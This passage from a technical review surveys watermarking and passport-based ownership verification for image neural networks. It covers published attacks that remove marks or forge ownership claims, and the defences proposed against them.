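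In the second case the extractor is private. The thief builds a substitute watermarking system, trains a remover against it and hopes that the remover also works on the real one. An and colleagues tried six substitutes. Against the group's method, five of the removers erased the mark from 98–100% of the pictures, and the best did so at 35.01 decibels, slightly better than with access to the extractor. The sixth erased it from 24% and ruined the pictures. Against Wu and colleagues' method, four of the six succeeded. A thief without the extractor cannot directly tell which removers have worked, so keeping it private still has some value.

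A year later, in *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering*, the same researchers (An, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presented an attack that needs neither the extractor nor the substitute system. It assumes only that the thief can use the service like any customer. If the thief sends a rain-free photograph to a deraining service, $M$ changes almost nothing, so the output differs from the original mainly by the mark. With enough such pairs, the thief can learn how $H$ behaves. The attack removed the mark from 100% of the pictures in deraining and in an image-editing task, with a best score of 34.69 decibels.

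In one check, they subtracted the clean picture from the one marked by $H$ and gave $R$ only the difference. $R$ still produced the logo, so a thief can separate the mark from the picture, even though its pattern is not the same each time.

The specialised attack may be unnecessary. For comparison, An and colleagues ran an existing method that encodes a picture with a general-purpose network and reconstructs it. This method needs no queries to the service beyond the marked pictures. It removed the group's mark from 100% of the deraining pictures at 32.67 decibels and from 98% of the edited pictures at 32.54 decibels. The new attack reached 32.60 decibels on the edited pictures.

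It is less clear which of the group's methods the 2025 study defeated. An and colleagues name the 2024 structure-consistency paper as their target, but state that its embedding and extraction are identical to those of the 2021 method. By the group's account they differ, since the 2024 method hides a colour along the edges and the 2021 method hides a fixed image. The study also scores extraction by normalized correlation with a fixed watermark instead of reading a colour code. The results are strong evidence against the 2021 method, but it is still unknown whether the colour code would survive the same attacks.

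Neither study trained surrogates on the cleaned pictures, so the last step of the theft is untested. It would probably succeed, since a surrogate can hardly learn a mark that is no longer there. But a blank output from $R$ shows only that $R$ cannot extract the mark, and the group has twice recovered a seemingly lost mark by retraining $R$ on the damaged pictures. An owner who obtained examples of the cleaned pictures could try the same.

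### Guarding the extractor and the service

To counter the 2025 attack, An and colleagues propose adding a filter to the service. It would compare each input with $M$'s output and, if the two were nearly the same, return the customer's picture unmarked, with a warning. The customer would gain nothing from this, because they already have that picture. An and colleagues did not test the filter, and a thief could look for inputs that $M$ changes just enough to pass it.

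They have done more to protect a public extractor. An, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder Gradient Shields*, leave $R$'s answer alone if it finds no mark. If it finds one, the service returns a slightly altered logo. Where $Z$ is $R$'s true output, $\delta$ is the stored watermark and $P$ is a matrix with small positive numbers on its diagonal, the service returns

$$Z^* = -PZ + (P + I)\delta$$

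Suppose a thief's remover shifts the output slightly, to $Z = \delta + d$. Substituting this gives $Z^* = \delta - Pd$. An honest user sees the logo as usual. The thief sees a much smaller change in the opposite direction, so following the feedback leads away from removal. Choosing new random values for $P$ at every query makes the distortion harder to undo.

In the tests, the attacker received the extractor's feedback directly instead of estimating it from queries. Without the shield, the remover erased the mark in deraining pictures at 37.95 decibels. With it, An and colleagues could still extract the mark in every setting, and the shield added less than 0.2 milliseconds per query. The first version, *Decoder Gradient Shield*, did not settle whether an attacker could reconstruct the true feedback from the altered output. The 2026 paper therefore adds two slower variants that disturb the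 extractor's input or one of its inner layers.

The shield has no effect on attacks that never query the extractor, which An and colleagues place outside its scope. These include the 2024 attack using substitute systems, the 2025 attack using rain-free photographs, and plain compression. The shield would not help an owner who keeps $R$ private.

*NWaaS* (2025) presents ShadowMark, a system whose ordinary output pictures carry no mark, so an attacker cannot remove the mark by compressing or cleaning them. The mark still passed to surrogates in 10 of the 12 cases in which the extraction attack succeeded. An independently trained model scored only 0.458 on normalized correlation. The group's own papers lack this kind of check on an innocent model. With ShadowMark, however, a picture from a rival's brochure would no longer be enough to identify a copy.

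## Tying a model's accuracy to a secret passport

Whereas the group's image watermarks address surrogates, its passport method addresses stolen weights and rival claims of ownership.

### Why an ordinary watermark can't settle a dispute

Fan and colleagues forged rival proofs of ownership against the weight and trigger watermarks, and explained why such forgeries are always possible. With those methods, a model's accuracy doesn't depend on the key an examiner uses to find the watermark. A forger can make a new key without changing the model, so the model's accuracy doesn't help an examiner tell the owner's key from the forger's.

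Fan and colleagues made a model's accuracy depend on a secret key, which they called a passport. An examiner checks that the passport produces the expected signature and that the model still classifies well when running with it. They offer a proof that such a scheme resists forgery, but it assumes that any forged passport lowers accuracy, which has to be tested by experiment.

They put the passport in the normalization layers, which keep the numbers flowing through a network in a convenient range. For each channel of features $x$, such a layer computes

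$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

It subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$. A network normally learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ directly. Fan and colleagues computed them from the passport $p$ and the weights $W$ of the preceding convolutional layer:

$$\gamma = \mathrm{Avg}(W * p_\gamma), \qquad \beta = \mathrm{Avg}(W * p_\beta)$$

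Here $*$ is convolution, and Avg reduces each channel to one number. A wrong passport gives wrong scales and shifts, which ruin the classification. To make the passports, they ran 20 images through a trained network of the same design and, for each layer, used the features of one image chosen at random.

In one version of the scheme, users receive the passport along with the model. This slows the model by about 10%, and users have to keep the passport safe. In another version, only the owner has the passport. Training then alternates between scales and shifts computed from the passport and ordinary ones, which are given to users.

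The second version doesn't work well with batch normalization, the most widely used kind of normalization. Batch normalization keeps running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ during training and uses them in testing. Features with the passport have very different statistics from features without it, so a shared average fits neither. Accuracy looked fine in training but fell sharply in testing. Fan and colleagues therefore switched to group normalization, which calculates the statistics for each input but often gives lower accuracy.

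### Two branches in each layer

Zhang and colleagues kept batch normalization and gave the passport its own statistics:

$$\hat{x} = \begin{cases} \gamma_0\,\dfrac{x-\mu_0(x)}{\sigma_0(x)} + \beta_0 & \text{without passport} \\[2ex] \gamma_1(p_\gamma)\,\dfrac{x-\mu_1(x)}{\sigma_1(x)} + \beta_1(p_\beta) & \text{with passport} \end{cases}$$

Users receive the first branch, which is an ordinary normalization layer. The owner keeps the second, whose scale passes through two small learned layers with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a simple nonlinear function $g$ between them:

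$$\gamma_1(p_\gamma) = w_2^T\, g(w_1^T v_\gamma), \qquad v_\gamma = \mathrm{Avg}(W * p_\gamma)$$

The shift $\beta_1$ comes from $p_\beta$ through the same two layers.

The owner fixes the passports first and then trains the two branches in turn, both using the same convolutional weights. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{trigger} + \lambda_2 \sum_i \max(\alpha_0 - b_i v_i,\, 0)$$

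The last term writes a signature into the weights. Each $b_i$ is a bit of the signature, either $+1$ or $-1$, and $v_i$ is the corresponding number in $v_\gamma$ or $v_\beta$. The term reaches zero once every $v_i$ has the same sign as $b_i$ and a magnitude of at least $\alpha_0$, a small constant.

If a suspect model performs the same task as the original, the owner inserts the secret branch and shows that accuracy is high with the true passport and falls sharply with others. If a thief has fine-tuned the model for a different task, accuracy on the original task can't serve as evidence, so the owner computes $v$ from the suspect model's weights and compares its signs with the signature.

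Both checks require the suspect's weights, which Zhang and colleagues expect the owner to obtain through law enforcement. To allow a first check over the internet, the owner can also train the model on about 100 trigger images, using $\mathcal{L}_{trigger}$, but this check is fragile. In tests by Fan and colleagues, a ResNet-18 that had recognised all its triggers recognised only 6.33% after it was fine-tuned from one dataset to another. If a stolen copy were fine-tuned this way, the owner might never gather enough evidence to demand the weights.

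### The cost in accuracy

ResNet-18 is an 18-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Zhang and colleagues measured the following accuracies, with passports in every normalization layer by default:

| Model | As delivered | With the true passport |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, batch normalization | 76.60% | – |
| Unprotected, group normalization | 72.43% | – |
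| Earlier method, batch normalization | 1.90% | 3.10% |
| Earlier method, group normalization | 67.19% | 64.51% |
| Passport-aware, group normalization | 69.99% | 66.48% |
| Passport-aware, batch normalization | 74.40% | 73.54% |
| Passport-aware, batch normalization, last three layers only | 76.22% | – |

The new method beats the earlier one by about seven points, more than four of which come from keeping batch normalization. Without the separate statistics or the two learned layers, the delivered model scored 2.05%. Separate statistics alone raised this to 73.84%, and the learned layers added about half a point.

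The earlier method did better in some other tests, where only the last layers had passports. Fan and colleagues reported 72.15% on the same task with group normalization, no worse than their unprotected network of that type. Two later papers tested both methods with batch normalization and passports in the last layers, but their results for the earlier method differ. *Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reported 76.68% for the earlier method and 76.28% for the passport-aware one. *CHIP* (Xu, Cui and Chang, 2025) reported 67.35% and 76.47%. In all these tests, passport-aware normalization came within a few points of an unprotected model, but its advantage over the earlier method depends on the set-up.

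### Removing the signature

Zhang and colleagues took models trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them on two new datasets. More than 98% of the signature survived in every case. After they pruned 90% of the parameters, more than 90% of the signature survived. They explain that the signature depends only on signs, so small changes to the weights seldom affect it.

Later measurements are less consistent. For ResNet-18 with batch normalization, fine-tuned from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that 99.93% of the bits still matched, while Xu and colleagues found 83.79%. Both groups trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at the same learning rate, and the papers don't explain the difference. Across eight such transfers per architecture, Xu and colleagues recovered about 87% of the bits on average. They count this as a failure because they require 95%.

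An 87% match is still far beyond chance. If unrelated bits agree half the time, the probability that at least $k$ of $n$ match is, by a bound that Liu and colleagues derive,

$$P \le \frac{1}{2^n}\left(\frac{en}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

The last three layers of the networks can hold at least about 320 bits. The probability of matching 278 or more of 320 bits by chance is below $10^{-40}$, so a threshold of 95% rejects some very strong evidence. This calculation assumes that the bits are independent and that the owner chose the passport and signature before seeing the suspect model.

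A thief can also hide the signature without changing the model's outputs. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that adds dummy neurons whose effects are zero or cancel out, or splits one neuron into two that together have the same effect. It then shuffles and rescales the neurons, so the passport no longer lines up with the weights. The attack needs no data or training, and it made verification no better than chance for nine published schemes, including both passport methods.

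Yan and colleagues could remove the dummy neurons, but they recovered the watermark only when they had the original model for comparison, which an owner would normally have. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recovered it without the original. They run test inputs through the suspect model and look for channels that are always silent, cancel out or rise and fall in proportion. They then merge these channels and adjust every later layer that uses them. This restored verification for every scheme they tested, including passport-aware normalization. The dummy-neuron attack therefore makes verification more laborious, but it doesn't permanently erase the signature in convolutional networks.

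### Forged passports

Zhang and colleagues modelled two forgers. The first, who has the model but not the passport, starts from random values and improves them by gradient descent. With these forged passports, the model reached 7.46% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 11.50% under the earlier method. On CIFAR-10 it reached 41.23%, well above the 10% expected by chance but less than half the score with the true passport.

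The second forger has stolen the genuine passport, as a former employee might, and wants it to produce a different signature. When this forger flipped 10% of the signs, accuracy fell to 6.21%, compared with 55.73% for the earlier method. A signature that shares 90% of its bits with the owner's is a poor basis for a rival claim, so this gap is less important than it looks. When 50% of the signs were flipped, the two methods had similar accuracy, at 5.49% and 6.93%.

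These tests do not cover an insider who changes the passport but keeps the signs. Fan and colleagues had already conceded that such a forgery passes the accuracy check, but they argued that the unchanged signs would still identify the owner. That argument is good if the signs spell the owner's name, which their scheme allows at eight bits per letter, but weak if the signature is an arbitrary string.

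Liu and colleagues tested an attack by this insider. They froze the model, added adjustable noise to the genuine passport, and trained the noise to make the passport as different as possible while preserving the accuracy and signature. Against passport-aware normalization on CIFAR-100, the model reached 76.03% accuracy with the forged passport, compared with 76.01% with the original, and the forgery matched every bit of the signature. Xu and colleagues repeated the attack with 30% of the training data and reached 75.66%, again with a perfect match. Liu and colleagues point out that once an owner has shown the passport in a public dispute, anyone can use it to make a forgery, not just former employees.

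In *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023), Chen, Tian and colleagues removed the need for the original passport. Their attacker has a little training data and a model whose passport-dependent scales and shifts are missing. Training new scales directly tends to leave their signs unchanged, so the attacker passes all of a layer's scales through a small added network, which makes the signs easier to flip. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data and ten passport layers, ResNet-18 recovered 92.87% accuracy, against 94.30% originally, and 38.55% of the signature bits differed from the original. With 10,000 images that the owner had never used, a similar model reached 92.17%, and 91.77% of the bits differed.

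Chen and colleagues list passport-aware normalization among their targets, but their experiments use the earlier formula, and they report no separate result for the group's method. Their attack also produces scales and shifts but doesn't construct a passport that would generate them.

For passport-aware normalization, that last step is easy, and the thief doesn't need to recover anything first. The delivered model already contains working values $\gamma_0$ and $\beta_0$. A thief can pick a random passport $p'$, compute $v'_\gamma$ and $v'_\beta$ from the stolen weights, and choose their own two small layers so that

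$$w_2^T\, g(w_1^T v'_\gamma) = \gamma_0, \qquad w_2^T\, g(w_1^T v'_\beta) = \beta_0$$

Two hidden units are enough to solve this exactly, unless $v'_\gamma$ and $v'_\beta$ are multiples of each other. If the thief also copies $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$, the forged branch behaves exactly like the delivered one. In the worked example it would score 74.40%, slightly more than the owner's passport branch. The thief can then claim whatever signs $p'$ produces as their signature. This forgery requires no training data, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it. To reject it, an examiner would need other evidence, such as a dated record of the owner's passport.

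### Hashing the passport

Liu and colleagues proposed a repair, which they call trapdoor normalization. They no longer let the owner choose the signature freely. Instead they compute it from the passport with a hash function, which turns any data into a string of bits that changes completely if the data change slightly:

$$b = \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{Hash}(p_\gamma))$$

Here sign turns each 0 into $-1$. A forger now needs a passport whose hash matches the signs that the same passport produces from the model's weights. Gradient descent can't find one, because each small adjustment scrambles the hash. In tests by Xu and colleagues, forged passports preserved accuracy and produced the embedded signs, but only about half of those signs agreed with the forged passport's hash, as expected by chance. The hash check also blocks the random-passport forgery described above. But it doesn't stop an insider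 from presenting the genuine passport as their own, so the owner still needs certified proof of whose passport it is.

Because of the hash, giving each customer a different passport also changes the signature, so the owner has to train a new model for each customer. *Steganographic Passport* (2024), from researchers at Nanyang Technological University, avoids this retraining by hiding each customer's identity image inside a copy of the owner's passport. The owner can recover the identity from the copy, and a one-way hash protects the original passport. According to Xu and colleagues, this method lets an online service check its users but gives the owner no control over copies that run offline.

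CHIP uses a chameleon hash, which behaves like an ordinary hash for everyone except the holder of a secret key. The key holder can find a second input that gives the same result:

$$\mathrm{CH}(m_o, r_o) = \mathrm{CH}(m_u, r_u)$$

Here $m_o$ is a hash of the owner's passport and $r_o$ is a certificate containing a readable copyright notice. The owner can give each user a different passport, with hash $m_u$, and calculate a certificate $r_u$ that gives the same signature. An examiner checks the accuracy, the signature and the hash, and then whether the certificate decodes to meaningful text. Only the owner's certificate does, so a user with a valid passport can't claim ownership.

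Xu and colleagues also feed the passport directly into the scales and shifts, which makes the model more sensitive to changes in the passport. In a test with five users on CIFAR-10, each user's copy worked normally with its own passport and scored below 21% with anyone else's. The accuracy check alone is still imperfect against an insider who has the original passport. AlexNet, an older image classifier, scored 48.24% on CIFAR-100 with a forged passport and 68.78% with the genuine one, but the gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 82.36% and 91.48%. The hash check rejected both forgeries. Training a protected ResNet-18 takes about 3.4 times as long as training an unprotected one.
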